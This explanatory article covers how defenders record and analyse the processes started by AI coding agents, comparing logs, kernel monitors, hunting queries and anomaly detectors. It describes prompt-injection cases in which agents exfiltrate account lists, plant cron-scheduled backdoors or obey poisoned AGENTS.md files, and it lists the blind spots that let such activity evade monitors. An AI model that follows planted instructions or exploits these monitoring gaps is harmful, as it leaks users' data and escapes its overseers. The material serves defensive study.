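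CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. It describes the layers as independent, which is only partly true. The containers and the process sandbox share a kernel inside the virtual machine, so one kernel flaw could defeat both, leaving only the virtual machine and the network limits to contain the attacker. The company also says its design guarantees that sensitive material cannot leave, but it can't guarantee this if any allowed destination can pass data on, as Ghosh's example shows.

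This setup heavily restricts the agent. By default, it can't push code, open a pull request or download from an arbitrary website. It needs a person's approval to install a system package, and the request fails if nobody answers. These restrictions suit a laboratory where agents practise attacks, but a developer who wants finished work in the repository would have to relax several of them.

A company needs to test whichever arrangement it chooses. IMDA notes that other settings in the container software sometimes stop network rules from taking effect. It recommends asking the agent to open files and use applications that should be out of its reach, and checking that every attempt fails.

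## Recording which processes an agent starts

Tests like these show whether the limits hold at the time of the test. To find out what an agent does the rest of the time, administrators need a record of the processes it starts. They have to begin recording before anything goes wrong, or they won't be able to follow Microsoft's advice to search the records from the whole period when a machine was vulnerable.

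### What a process event contains

Monitoring software writes a process event each time a program starts. In this invented example, Gemini CLI runs a project's tests:

```
time           2026-11-12 14:03:07.412
program        /usr/bin/bash
command line   bash -c "npm test"
user           maria
directory      /home/maria/shop
parent         /usr/bin/node /usr/local/bin/gemini
ancestors      node, bash, gnome-terminal
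```

The program's path shows only that the Bash shell started, which happens constantly on a developer's machine. The command line shows what Bash ran, and the working directory shows which project it ran in. The parent and earlier ancestor processes connect the command to the agent. Without them, an investigator could not tell whether Maria had typed the command herself.

An investigator who matches a child process to its parent by process number alone may pick the wrong parent, because operating systems reuse the numbers that identify running processes. A parent can also exit before its child, in which case the system assigns the child a new parent. An attacker can exploit this by having a short-lived process start the one that does the damage.

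### Collecting events on Windows, macOS and Linux

Windows can record each program start in its security log as event 4688. According to Turner's *Command line process auditing*, the event omits the command line unless an administrator turns on a separate setting. Sysmon, a monitoring tool that Microsoft now builds into Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 as an optional feature, records more detail. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* lists the command lines of both the process and its parent, a hash (a fingerprint of the program file) and an identifier that stays unique even when Windows reuses a process number. Sysmon records only each process's immediate parent, so other software has to follow the identifiers from event to event to rebuild the whole process tree.

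On macOS, monitoring programs receive events through Apple's Endpoint Security framework. Apple's *es_process_t* lists the fields that describe a process, including its current parent, its original parent and the process that macOS holds responsible for it. Administrators can print the events with Apple's eslogger tool, as Huntress' *Endpoint Security in a macOS World* shows.

Linux monitors commonly use eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel after the kernel has checked them. An eBPF program can report every program start on the machine without changing the software it observes. Falco, an open-source monitor that can use eBPF, offers the most detail on a process's ancestry. Its rules can refer to the parent, grandparent and earlier ancestors, and to the command line of each, according to Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs*.

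| | Sysmon on Windows | Endpoint Security on macOS | Falco on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Process and parent | Process | Process and its ancestors |
| Ancestry | Parent, with a unique identifier | Parent, original parent and responsible process | Any level |
| Working directory | Yes | In newer versions of the event | Yes |
| Evidence of which program ran | Hash of the file | Code signature | Path and file number |

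Falco cuts off arguments after 4,096 bytes, and the Linux kernel limits process names to 16 characters. The argument limit matters more for agents, because a model can put a whole script on one command line and the record may be missing the end. Elastic's *Sysmon Event ID 1* warns that Sysmon produces a great deal of data unless administrators tailor its configuration. However, a filter that drops routine shells would drop most of what a coding agent does.

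A monitor on a Linux host can record programs inside containers, which share the host's kernel, but not inside virtual machines. A company that isolates its agents in micro-VMs therefore also needs a monitor inside each one.

### The agent's own log

Agent runtimes can also keep logs. Anthropic says Claude Code can export a timed record of each model request and tool execution, along with events for prompts and tool results. For MCP servers, Red Hat advises logging each tool that runs, its parameters, the time, and the user or access token it ran for.

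These logs can show why an agent did something, which process events cannot. If an agent starts a download, the process event is the same whether the developer asked for it or a planted instruction on a web page triggered it. The prompt and tool results in them usually show which it was.

An agent's log typically records tool calls but not the processes they start. Hernández and Lo Prete captured ten seconds of coding with Falco and Sysdig's own software. The operating system registered 64 program starts in that time, while a log with one entry per tool call would have had five entries.

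The gap can be larger when an agent writes scripts. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a batch tool that ran many operations in one call. The agent used the tool for about 86% of its 1,283 actions, and the logs recorded only one call per script. The logs also included each script's text, so an investigator could have tried to work out the individual actions, but Theodoro's test assumed that nobody did.

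A log entry can also be too incomplete to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned. An auditor would know that the agent used the database, but not what it did there.

The two kinds of record therefore fail in different places:

| Event | Agent's own log | Process events |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, or a planted instruction | Usually recorded | Missing |
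| A shell command the model requests | Recorded | Recorded |
| Programs that a script or test starts | Usually missing | Recorded |
| A helper program the runtime starts by itself | Often missing | Recorded |
| A file the runtime edits without starting a program | Recorded | Missing, unless the monitor also records file events |
| A call to a remote MCP server | Recorded | Missing, unless the monitor also records connections |

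Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, found the same division when they ran the logging product Langfuse alongside their own kernel monitor. Langfuse recorded the agent's prompts and model calls. But when the agent's script wrote a file and an independent program later read it, Langfuse did not record what that program did next. As they acknowledge, Langfuse could have tracked this if every program involved had passed along an identifier, but a script that an agent has just written will not normally do that.

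### Can the agent's log be trusted?

An agent that writes its own log may also be able to change it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, placed a forged entry in the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the researchers resumed the sessions, all three agents accepted the entry as a message from the user. An investigator reading the transcript could also mistake the entry for a real user message.

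Developers sometimes protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain doesn't reveal entries that the software never wrote or that were false from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent runtime's own log. The hash chain revealed none, while a log kept outside the runtime revealed all 28.

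Records can also go missing without an attacker. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the programs that forwarded two sets of logs, for 15 to 45 seconds at a time in runs lasting about two minutes. The agents' own records lost 19% of actions on average, and the receiving servers' logs lost 30%. Neither lost any when the forwarding programs ran normally. These outages were deliberately severe, but they show that administrators should monitor log delivery and not assume an agent is idle because no records arrive.

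A monitor outside the agent records process events, which makes them harder for the agent to falsify, but someone with administrator rights can still switch the monitor off. Sysmon does not hide itself from attackers. Sending each event to another machine as soon as it occurs at least preserves the events recorded before the monitor was switched off.

### Recognising the agent

To attribute a process to an agent, monitoring software must first recognise the agent, and the program field may not name it. Hernández and Lo Prete found that three popular coding agents look quite different to the operating system:

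- **Claude Code** is packaged with Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. It appears as a Bun executable in a folder that depends on how the user installed it.
- **Codex CLI** is a standalone program written in Rust, with its own path.
- **Gemini CLI** is a script that runs in Node.js, the most common program for running JavaScript outside a browser. The operating system reports the program as Node.

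In the example event above, Gemini runs as a Node process, and the only sign of it is the script's path in the parent's command line. A rule that matched programs named "gemini" would miss it. Matching every Node process would include a lot of unrelated software, because developers also use Node for web servers, build tools and much else. A code signature doesn't help much, because it would identify Node and not the script.

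Hernández and Lo Prete therefore mapped each agent's installation paths and typical ancestor processes separately. Once the software has recognised the runtime, it can use the process tree to trace the runtime's descendants back to it, whatever programs they are.

Microsoft does something similar with Defender for Endpoint, its endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which records activity on a machine and raises alerts or blocks actions. Shteinberg (2026) says in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that Defender can find more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS, and shows each agent's user, connected MCP servers and settings such as automatic approval. This provides some of the information missing from ordinary software inventories.

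A list of known products will not include an agent that a company has built itself with LangChain, and such an agent may look like any other Python program. Its developers can tell the monitoring team which script to look for. They can also run the agent under a separate account, so that the team can identify it by the user field without knowing any paths.

### Linking a process to a model's reply

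Even with both records, an investigator has to work out which model reply led to which process. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, present an open-source system that does this without relying on the agent's log. It uses eBPF to collect both sides itself:

1. **Read the model traffic.** The connection to the model is encrypted, but the runtime hands each request to an encryption library as readable text and gets each reply back the same way. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's read and write functions, copies the text there, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.
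2. **Follow the processes.** Other probes report when a process forks (creates a copy of itself) or starts a new program, and when it opens a file or a connection. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
3. **Link the two.** AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether it acted within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether its arguments match a file name, web address or command in that reply.
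4. **Assess the result.** A second language model receives the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

The three checks in the linking step compensate for each other's weaknesses. Ancestry connects a process to the agent but not to a particular reply. Timing narrows the choice of reply, but two replies can come close together, and a common file name may occur in many replies. A test worker that starts 30 seconds into a test run falls outside the time window, but its ancestry leads back to a shell that started within it.

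Zheng and colleagues call the resulting links definitive, which seems too strong. A match on all three is good evidence, but they did not measure how often AgentSight links a process to the wrong reply or misses a link.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a prompt injection. A coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, covering the attack from the first page to the final transfer, and a second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. The reduction is useful because a person can read 37 events, but this was only one attack, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model flags harmless sessions.

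AgentSight lengthened three tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. The evaluation included only three runs of each task in each condition. The 4.9% increase was a difference of 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

### Following a file to a later process

AgentSight's process filter can miss programs that an agent schedules to run later. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later cron, the standard Linux scheduler, starts the script. AgentSight discards the event because cron does not descend from the agent. The time window has also closed by then.

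*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling whatever the agent touches. It also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it detects a new prompt, it gives the thread that sent it a numbered label, and any process that thread starts inherits the label. If a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. Network sockets, the endpoints of a connection, pass on labels in much the same way.

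Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on an attack of this kind, in which the scheduled script gave an outsider a command line on the machine. The agent's script carried a label from the moment it was written, and the label spread to cron, the new shell and the shell's network connection. AgentLoupe could then trace the connection back to the model interaction that had produced the script.

The other test used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read at the start of a session. One session added a malicious instruction to the file, and a later session followed it after an ordinary request from the user. The label on the file linked the two sessions, although the first had not started the second.

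If every file an agent reads or writes passes on its label, much of the machine may soon appear connected to one old prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing a link to the earlier one, so investigators can follow the link without having every later event merged into the same chain.

Labelling makes AgentLoupe slower than AgentSight. Bao and colleagues ran both on the same machine, five times per task:

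| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The individual AgentSight figures differ between the two tests, but the tasks also differed. With labelling turned off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little. The higher overhead of labelling during compilation is more convincing, because compilation involves many files and little waiting for a model.

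The evidence that AgentLoupe works is more limited than the evidence on its overhead. It comes only from the two attacks that Bao and colleagues designed. They say they have not measured how often labels reach unrelated processes or fail to reach related ones. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks follows from AgentSight's design, but they list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work.

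Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, labels processes and files in a similar way but does not read model traffic. It reconstructed the same scripted chain of events in all 120 runs, on two types of processor. The runs show that its results are repeatable, but not how well it would work with the variety of a real developer's machine. Its file labels disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel clears its record of the file from memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart before the scheduled job runs would presumably break its chain too.

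### Hooks inside the agent

Security products can also observe an agent through its hooks, the same feature that the malicious npm packages used to run their commands in Claude Code. Microsoft Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response before the model acts on it. In audit mode Defender only records a suspected prompt injection, and in block mode it stops the agent.

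Hooks therefore offer a chance to catch a planted instruction before it has started any process, which process monitoring cannot do. Defender's alerts also include the process tree, so an analyst can see the suspicious text and the agent's processes together. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* announces a similar product, on the grounds that ordinary endpoint controls can't monitor prompts and tool calls.

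However, Defender checks only at those three points, not continuously. In Datadog's test of Codex, a project's configuration started a program before there was any prompt or tool call to inspect. The GitSpawn attacks likewise used Git commands that the agents ran in the background. Process events would have recorded both the program and the Git commands. Hooks also run only when the runtime calls them, so an attacker who has taken over the runtime may be able to avoid them.

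Microsoft's documentation lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported agents, although Shteinberg wrote in June 2026 that support for OpenClaw and Codex was coming soon. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the feature is in preview and requires Windows machines that receive beta updates. The instructions recommend one to two weeks in audit mode to look for false alarms before expanding its use.

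### Private data in the records

All of these records can contain secrets. Turner warns that command lines may include passwords or personal data, which anyone allowed to read the Windows security log can see. On macOS, a program-start event also gives access to the program's environment variables, according to Apple's *es_event_exec_t*. Developers often keep access keys in these variables.

Recording model traffic is more intrusive. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy what the developer typed and the contents of files the runtime sent to the model, which may include unreleased code or customers' data. The requests normally also contain the key to the model account. Both systems give their findings to another language model for analysis. If that model runs on an outside provider's servers, the company sends the material to one more place.

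The agents' own folders already pose some of this risk. Hernández and Lo Prete note that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI keep access tokens and session data in predictable places that any process under the same user account can read. A central store of this data from every developer would be a much more attractive target.

Red Hat advises removing sensitive values from logged parameters. This is sensible for passwords and keys, but removing whole arguments could leave too little detail to reconstruct the action, a problem *Auditable Agents* warns about. Keeping the real credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox reduces the need for such removal, because the agent's commands and prompts then contain only placeholders.

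Deleting old records protects privacy but shortens the period that investigators can search. If a company keeps process events for only 30 days, it cannot check the first two months of activity on a machine that became vulnerable three months ago. It could keep process events for longer than prompts, since investigators can start looking for unexpected child processes without the prompts. It could also limit access to the prompts to the few people who investigate incidents.

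## Identifying unusual process flows

An investigator who searches the records for unexpected child processes first has to decide what to expect. An unusual process flow is a chain of process starts, file writes or connections that does not fit what the agent normally does. Defenders can describe such chains in advance, or use software that learns an agent's usual behaviour from past records and reports departures from it. Five methods are in use, from simple written rules to software that learns from activity across the whole machine:

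| Method | Input | Test | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-child rule | One process event | Did a listed parent start a listed child? | Matching events | Anything further down the process tree |
| Ancestry rule | An event and the process's ancestors | Does the process descend from an agent, and did it do something suspicious? | Alerts tied to an agent | Programs that a scheduler or the operating system starts later |
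| Event sequence | Events in time order | Did events occur in a suspicious order, or in an unfamiliar one? | A match, or a count of unfamiliar sequences | Attacks made of familiar steps |
| Rarity | Counts of past events | How seldom does this parent start this child? | A score for each event | Attacks that use common programs |
| Whole-graph anomaly detection | Processes, files, connections and the links between them | How far does this part of the graph depart from the normal pattern? | Suspicious items or groups of items | Attacks that resemble normal work |

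### Parent-child rules

Microsoft published hunting queries along with its account of the Semantic Kernel flaws. A hunting query is a search that an analyst runs over stored records, in this case the process events that Defender collects. The main Semantic Kernel query works as follows:

1. Take all process starts from the last 30 days.
2. Keep those whose parent has "semantic kernel" in its command line or its folder path, in any capitalisation and with or without a space, hyphen or underscore between the words.
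3. Of these, keep the ones where the child is one of 21 named programs.
4. Show the time, machine, account, and the names and command lines of both processes, with the newest first.

The 21 programs include command shells, tools that can download files or run code, and tools that show who is signed in and what is on the network. One is `certutil`, a Windows certificate utility that attackers often use to download files. A hotel-search agent does not need to start any of them.

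A companion query covers agents that run on .NET. It matches when the parent process is `dotnet.exe`, the parent's command line contains "semantic kernel" or one of two related names, and the child process is one of eight programs.

The condition on the parent's name is the weakest part of both queries. Semantic Kernel is a library, and the command that starts a program doesn't normally name the libraries it uses. If a developer starts the hotel agent with `python hotel_agent.py`, the main query could return nothing even if an attacker has opened a shell. Administrators should add the names of their own agents' scripts to this condition. They may also need to extend the 30-day limit, since an agent can be vulnerable for much longer.

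Microsoft supplies three queries for AutoGen Studio. One has the same structure as the main Semantic Kernel query, but looks for AutoGen Studio as the parent process and any of 12 shells and other tools as the child. Another searches network records for connections to the MCP interface with launch parameters in the address. This query works best with a sensor that records WebSocket requests inside the machine.

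The remaining query looks for an agent's browser visiting outside sites. It finds processes whose parent is a Python or Node program with AutoGen or a browser-automation tool in its command line, then matches them with connections to sites other than a few Microsoft domains. It matches by machine and process ID without comparing times, so over 30 days a reused ID could link a browser to another program's connection. It also doesn't check whether AutoGen Studio was running at the time.

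### Which parent to watch

In AutoJack, the malicious page was open in the agent's browser, so an analyst might expect the browser to be the parent of the attacker's program. The process tree in fact looked roughly like this:

```
├── AutoGen Studio          received the page's request
│   └── attacker's program
└── summarising agent
    └── browser             opened the malicious page
```

Microsoft confirmed in its demonstration that AutoGen Studio started the program, not the browser, so a rule that looked for shells started by the browser would have found nothing. The process to watch is the one that contains the code sink. In AutoJack that was the control interface, and in the hotel search it was the agent itself.

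Even with the right parent process, the AutoGen Studio query would have missed Microsoft's own demonstration, because the demonstration started the Windows calculator, which is not one of the 12 listed programs. An attacker is more likely to want a shell, but could also supply a program with an unlisted name.

An allowlist of child processes would work better in this case. AutoGen Studio's MCP interface exists to start MCP servers, so a company that knows which servers it uses can flag any other child process. The hotel agent may need no child processes. An allowlist is impractical for a coding agent because it has too many legitimate child processes and they change too often.

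### What the queries miss

Checking only the direct parent and the child's name leaves four large gaps:

| What the attacker does | Why the query misses it | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an unlisted program, which then starts a shell | The shell is the agent's grandchild | The shell's full ancestry |
| Renames a listed program | The new name isn't on the list | The file's hash or signature |
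| Runs code inside the agent's own process | No new process starts | The agent's file access and connections |
| Saves a file that runs at the next sign-in | Windows starts the program, so the agent isn't its parent | The original file write |

Code that runs inside the agent's own process is a particular problem with the hotel-search flaw, because the attacker's text runs as Python inside a Python program. That code could read a file and send it away without starting another process. Microsoft's hunting queries for Semantic Kernel search only for process starts, so an empty result doesn't show that nobody exploited the flaw, and analysts have to check connections and autostart files separately.

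CVE-2026-25592 let a prompt save a script in the Windows Startup folder. The script might not run for days afterward, but a rule that reported any agent writing to that folder would raise an alert when the script was saved.

### Elastic's rule for OpenClaw

Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) is a parent-child process rule for continuous monitoring on Windows, macOS and Linux. The parent process must be Node, with OpenClaw or one of its two earlier names in the command line. This rule identifies the agent more reliably than the Semantic Kernel query because OpenClaw is a program with its own name, while Semantic Kernel is a library inside other programs.

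The listed child processes include shells, Python, and tools for downloading files, decoding text and changing file permissions. Elastic cites malicious skills that used disguised download commands to target cryptocurrency wallets and credentials.

The rule ignores four exact commands, all variants of two lookups that list other devices on the local network. OpenClaw presumably runs these lookups routinely. Because the whole command must match, an attacker couldn't hide another command by adding it to one of the four.

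Elastic gives the rule medium severity, with a risk score of 47. That seems right because the agent opens shells to do what its owner asks, so on a busy installation most alerts would probably come from those requests.

### Ancestry rules

An ancestry rule looks further up the process tree, so it can catch a shell that is the agent's grandchild. Elastic (2026) publishes one that starts from alerts its endpoint software has raised, such as those for a malicious file or suspicious behaviour. The rule collects the unique identifiers of AI tools that have started other processes, then checks whether any of those identifiers belongs to an ancestor of the process that caused the alert.

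If one does, the rule raises a new alert with critical severity and a risk score of 99. The higher score makes sense because OpenClaw ordinarily runs shells but not malware. But the rule only helps analysts decide which alerts to read first, and it can't find an attack that nothing else has flagged.

It leaves out alerts from four other rules, probably to avoid reporting the same event twice. Three of those rules mention AI tools in their names, and the fourth mentions code editors.

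The rule's description refers to the process and its direct parent, but the query searches the whole recorded ancestry, so it also catches alerts about the agent's grandchildren. However, a process is not its own ancestor, so the query appears to miss alerts about the agent's own process unless another AI tool started it. The rule also recognises most tools by program name. For example, it looks for "gemini-cli", although Gemini CLI runs as Node.

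Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for four behaviours of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI:

- **Installation:** a package manager, download tool or installer starts a process that matches an agent's installation pattern.
- **Outside access to agent settings:** a process that doesn't belong to the agent's family reads or writes the folder where the agent keeps its tokens and settings.
- **Sensitive file reads:** the agent or one of its descendants opens a file such as a stored credential.
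- **Safety-disabling flags:** someone starts the agent with an option that turns off its approval prompts or sandbox.

The rule for sensitive files applies to processes in the agent's process tree, while the rule for the agent's settings applies to processes outside it. The settings need protection because a stolen token gives an attacker ready access to a model account. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders documented malware that used one of OpenAI's services as a hidden channel for commands.

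None of the four rules treats a shell as suspicious in itself, which is sensible for coding agents. Some will still produce many alerts on developers' machines. Backup software may read the settings folder for legitimate reasons. Many developers routinely switch off permission checks, so most alerts from the rule on flags could come from this routine use. That rule is more useful where company policy forbids the option, and it raises an alert before the agent has done anything.

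Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned the rules against production workloads but give no false-alarm rate. They also note that many existing rules, such as those that detect a shell connecting to an outside server, work on agents unchanged.

### Event sequences

Events that are harmless on their own can be suspicious when they occur in a particular order. A rule might flag an agent that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it within a minute. Each step is routine for a coding agent. The full sequence is less common, but installing a development tool can also produce it.

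Software can also learn which sequences are normal. The idea goes back to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), in which Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues described a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of system calls it makes. Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, write and close. With sequences of three calls, its normal profile has two entries:

```
open   read   write
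read   write  close
```

If the program later makes the calls open, read, connect, write and close, the detector gets three sequences:

```
open     read     connect
read     connect  write
connect  write    close
```

A single unexpected connection has left none of the sequences matching the profile. The detector reports a process when it finds too many sequences that are not in the profile. Nobody has to describe the attack in advance, but an attacker who uses only sequences in the profile can avoid detection.

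The method works best for a program with a narrow job, such as a print server. A coding agent runs whatever programs a project contains, and these may differ between projects.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested modern sequence detectors on agents. They recorded system calls in 4,047 sessions, most of which involved an attempted attack or its harmless counterpart in Claude Code. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

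A model trained on the order of calls in harmless sessions had an AUC of 0.517. Three other models given the individual events did little better, at 0.553 to 0.578. Of those three, the two that worked without using event order scored slightly higher than the one that used it. A model given a summary of each session, with event counts and lists of addresses and files, reached 0.836.

King and colleagues suggest that agent sessions are too short and varied for sequence methods designed around long-running servers. They didn't test Forrest's original method, but their results give little reason to expect the order of individual system calls to reveal much about an agent.

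### Rarity

Rarity can be measured directly from past process events. A simple score is:

rarity = −log₂ P(child | parent)

P(child | parent) is the share of the parent's past children that were this program. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the event is half as likely. In this invented example, an agent runtime has started 10,000 children:

| Child | Times started | Share | Rarity |
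|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 7,000 | 70% | 0.5 bits |
| Git | 2,000 | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Python | 990 | 9.9% | 3.3 bits |
| Compiler | 9 | 0.09% | 10.1 bits |
| Certificate utility | 1 | 0.01% | 13.3 bits |

An analyst could review the programs from the highest score down, starting with the certificate utility. A program that had never appeared would have an infinite score, so real systems usually add a small amount to every count.

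Unlike the hunting queries, this method needs no list of dangerous programs. However, it gives an attacker's shell the same 0.5-bit score as the other 7,000 shells. Including the full command line would distinguish between them, but an agent writes new commands for each task, so almost every command would then look rare.

Changes of task cause a related problem. Suppose the developer asks the agent to deal with some expired test certificates, and the agent runs the certificate utility another 40 times. Every run is legitimate, but the first few look like the most suspicious events recorded so far. By the end, the utility accounts for 41 of 10,040 child processes and its score has fallen to 7.9 bits, so an attacker who uses it the following week will attract less attention.

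Individually rare events can also be common as a group. If the 10,000 child processes included 300 different programs that had each run once, 3% of all process starts would score 13.3 bits. Separate counts for each project would help, but each count would then be based on fewer events.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) uses a simpler test of rarity for network connections. It is a "new terms" rule, which raises an alert when a value appears for the first time. It covers AI tools on macOS and some programs that run JavaScript packages, and has medium severity. An agent that researches a new topic will visit new sites, so many first visits will be harmless.

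The rule's exclusions are much broader than the four exact commands excluded by Elastic's OpenClaw rule. They cover every address under dozens of domains, including those of Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare's storage service and GitHub's file hosting. This prevents many alerts about ordinary downloads, but an attacker can also rent space or post files on these services.

The rule also checks only the process that makes the connection. If an agent starts the download tool `curl`, the rule misses the connection because `curl` makes it and is not on the list. Checking the process's ancestry as well would catch such connections but produce more alerts.

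### Whole-graph anomaly detection

A provenance graph represents each process, file and network connection as a node, and each event between them as a link with a time and direction. In the Startup-folder attack, the graph would link the agent to the script it saved, the script to the process that later ran it, and that process to the attacker's server. These links would connect the agent to the server even though the agent isn't an ancestor of the process that ran the script.

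Most recent detectors learn from a graph of normal activity and give a higher score to parts of a new graph that don't fit. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) groups these detectors by what they output. Some give one score to an entire graph, which doesn't tell an analyst where to look. Others flag individual nodes, and a few identify groups of connected nodes that an analyst can follow from one event to the next.

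A graph can contain only what the monitor records. For example, the process and file monitor that Cui and colleagues built for agents doesn't record access to files that a program has mapped into its memory. It also links every finished child process back to its parent, even if the parent never used the child's output. A detector using those records would lack some links and have others that mean little.

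Graph detectors have performed very well on public test data, most of it from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five of them on records from a technology company's security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows machines and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. The table shows the AUC of each detector in four of the tests:

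| Detector | Windows test machine | Same machine, trained on a real user's | Cryptocurrency mining attack | Long-term data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NodLink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The detectors did well when they were trained on activity from the clean test machine and then tested on an attack against it. When they were trained on activity from a real user's computer instead, the average fell by 27 percentage points. That user's normal downloads and connections made the attacker's look less unusual.

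Xiao and colleagues also report a fall of 38 points when detectors trained on Linux were tested on Windows. In the opposite direction, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.64, which they attribute to more varied training data from Windows.

The two attacks in the last columns were real. The miners had compromised more than 2,000 cloud servers, and the researchers trained the detectors on the four days before the attack reached one of them. In the data theft, the attacker had got in before monitoring began, so the detectors learned some of the attacker's behaviour as normal.

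NodLink did best on both attacks. It compares the text of command lines, and the miners' encoded commands looked nothing like the server's usual ones. Even with that advantage, it flagged about 40,000 harmless processes along with about 27,000 malicious ones. The advantage might not carry over to a coding agent, whose commands are often long and new. Orthrus raised only nine false alarms, but it found only nine of nearly 32,000 malicious items.

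These totals overstate the analyst's work, because one program can run thousands of times. NodLink's alerts on the mining attack covered 112 distinct malicious items and 321 harmless ones, few enough for a person to review.

### Why the graph detectors raised false alarms

On a Windows machine whose activity changed daily, Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one day and tested them on the following week. Magic, Flash and NodLink wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless items. The researchers found three causes:

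- **Sparse activity:** the training data contained the behaviour, but only rarely. In one case, a Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information, and all of them became false alarms.
- **Unknown activity:** the behaviour was new, as when a user downloaded many images during an online meeting.
- **Changed details:** a familiar activity involved new file names, command parameters or addresses.

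A coding agent is likely to produce all three whenever its task changes. DARPA's data makes normal activity look more stable than it is. In one DARPA dataset, more than 96% of processes had fewer than a fifth of their events marked as unfamiliar. On a real machine, this was true of about 65% of processes, and another 20% or so had only unfamiliar events.

Xiao and colleagues reduced NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping processes that behaved alike and dismissing any group larger than 20. This could dismiss a real attack made up of many similar processes, as the mining attack was, and the researchers don't show that that attack would still be detected after filtering. They also suggest reviewing one example from each group, which is safer and would still cut the work by about two thirds.

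Their data came from one company, and they chose the attacks by investigating alerts from a rule-based system. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about attacks that such rules miss, where a learning detector should be most useful.

Language models can help interpret a graph, but they need information about what is normal. Zheng, He and colleagues found that an earlier system had described routine monitoring commands as reconnaissance by an attacker. Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the model a record of the machine's usual activity, which improved its reports more than any other part they tested. For an agent, the difficult part would be keeping such a record up to date.

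Models also become less reliable as logs get noisier. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian et al., 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On average, 89% of the items they reported in an older set of DARPA logs were malicious, compared with 61% in a newer, noisier set. Newer models may handle the noise better. The benchmark also trimmed each log to the attack and equal periods before and after it, whereas a defender watching a live machine wouldn't know which period to examine.

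### Tests on agents

The evaluations of ANCHOR, the five graph detectors in the industrial study and the models in *HIDBench* include no results on agent workloads. Microsoft and Elastic give no detection or false-alarm rates for their rules. King and colleagues ran the most detailed test on agents, comparing detectors on the same recorded sessions.

They began by adapting the Falco default rules that their recordings could support. Every session, harmless or malicious, triggered at least one rule. Claude Code normally starts shells, reads system account files and writes hidden temporary files, all of which Falco's rules treat as suspicious on a server. The number of rules matched did little to distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.57.

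Detectors that learned from agent sessions did considerably better. King and colleagues tested them on types of attack that they had left out of the training data:

| Detector | Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | System calls | 0.57 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | Counts from system calls | 0.75 |
| XGBoost | The same counts, plus features of prompts and tool calls | 0.85 |
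| A language model trained for the task | Summary of system calls | 0.92 |

The language model's result depended partly on details of the experiment. When the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained the model, its AUC fell to 0.76. For safety, the simulated attacks sent stolen data to reserved addresses that an ordinary session would have no reason to contact, so the model may have learned to recognise specific addresses, which real attackers can change.

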